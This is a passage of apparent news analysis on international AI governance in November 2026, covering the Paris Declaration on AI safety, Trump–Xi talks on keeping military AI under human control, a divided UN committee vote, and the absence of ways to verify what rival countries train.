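Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that a wider group of governments, researchers and AI companies met in Paris on November 9 and promised to check whether the most powerful models have dangerous abilities and to warn each other when something goes seriously wrong. Their *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

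Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. China's official account didn't describe a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement, AsiaOne reports. The agreement concerns how armies use AI and doesn't limit how capable it may become. It is also very hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved the AI's.

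Countries other than the United States are also divided over the UN's role. On November 25 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution on AI governance that supports using the UN as a forum for countries to discuss civilian uses of AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union and the United States both objected, even though several EU members had signed the September declaration.

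None of these agreements gives the United States or China a way to check what the other is training. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware for such checks before the two countries are ready for a deal. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
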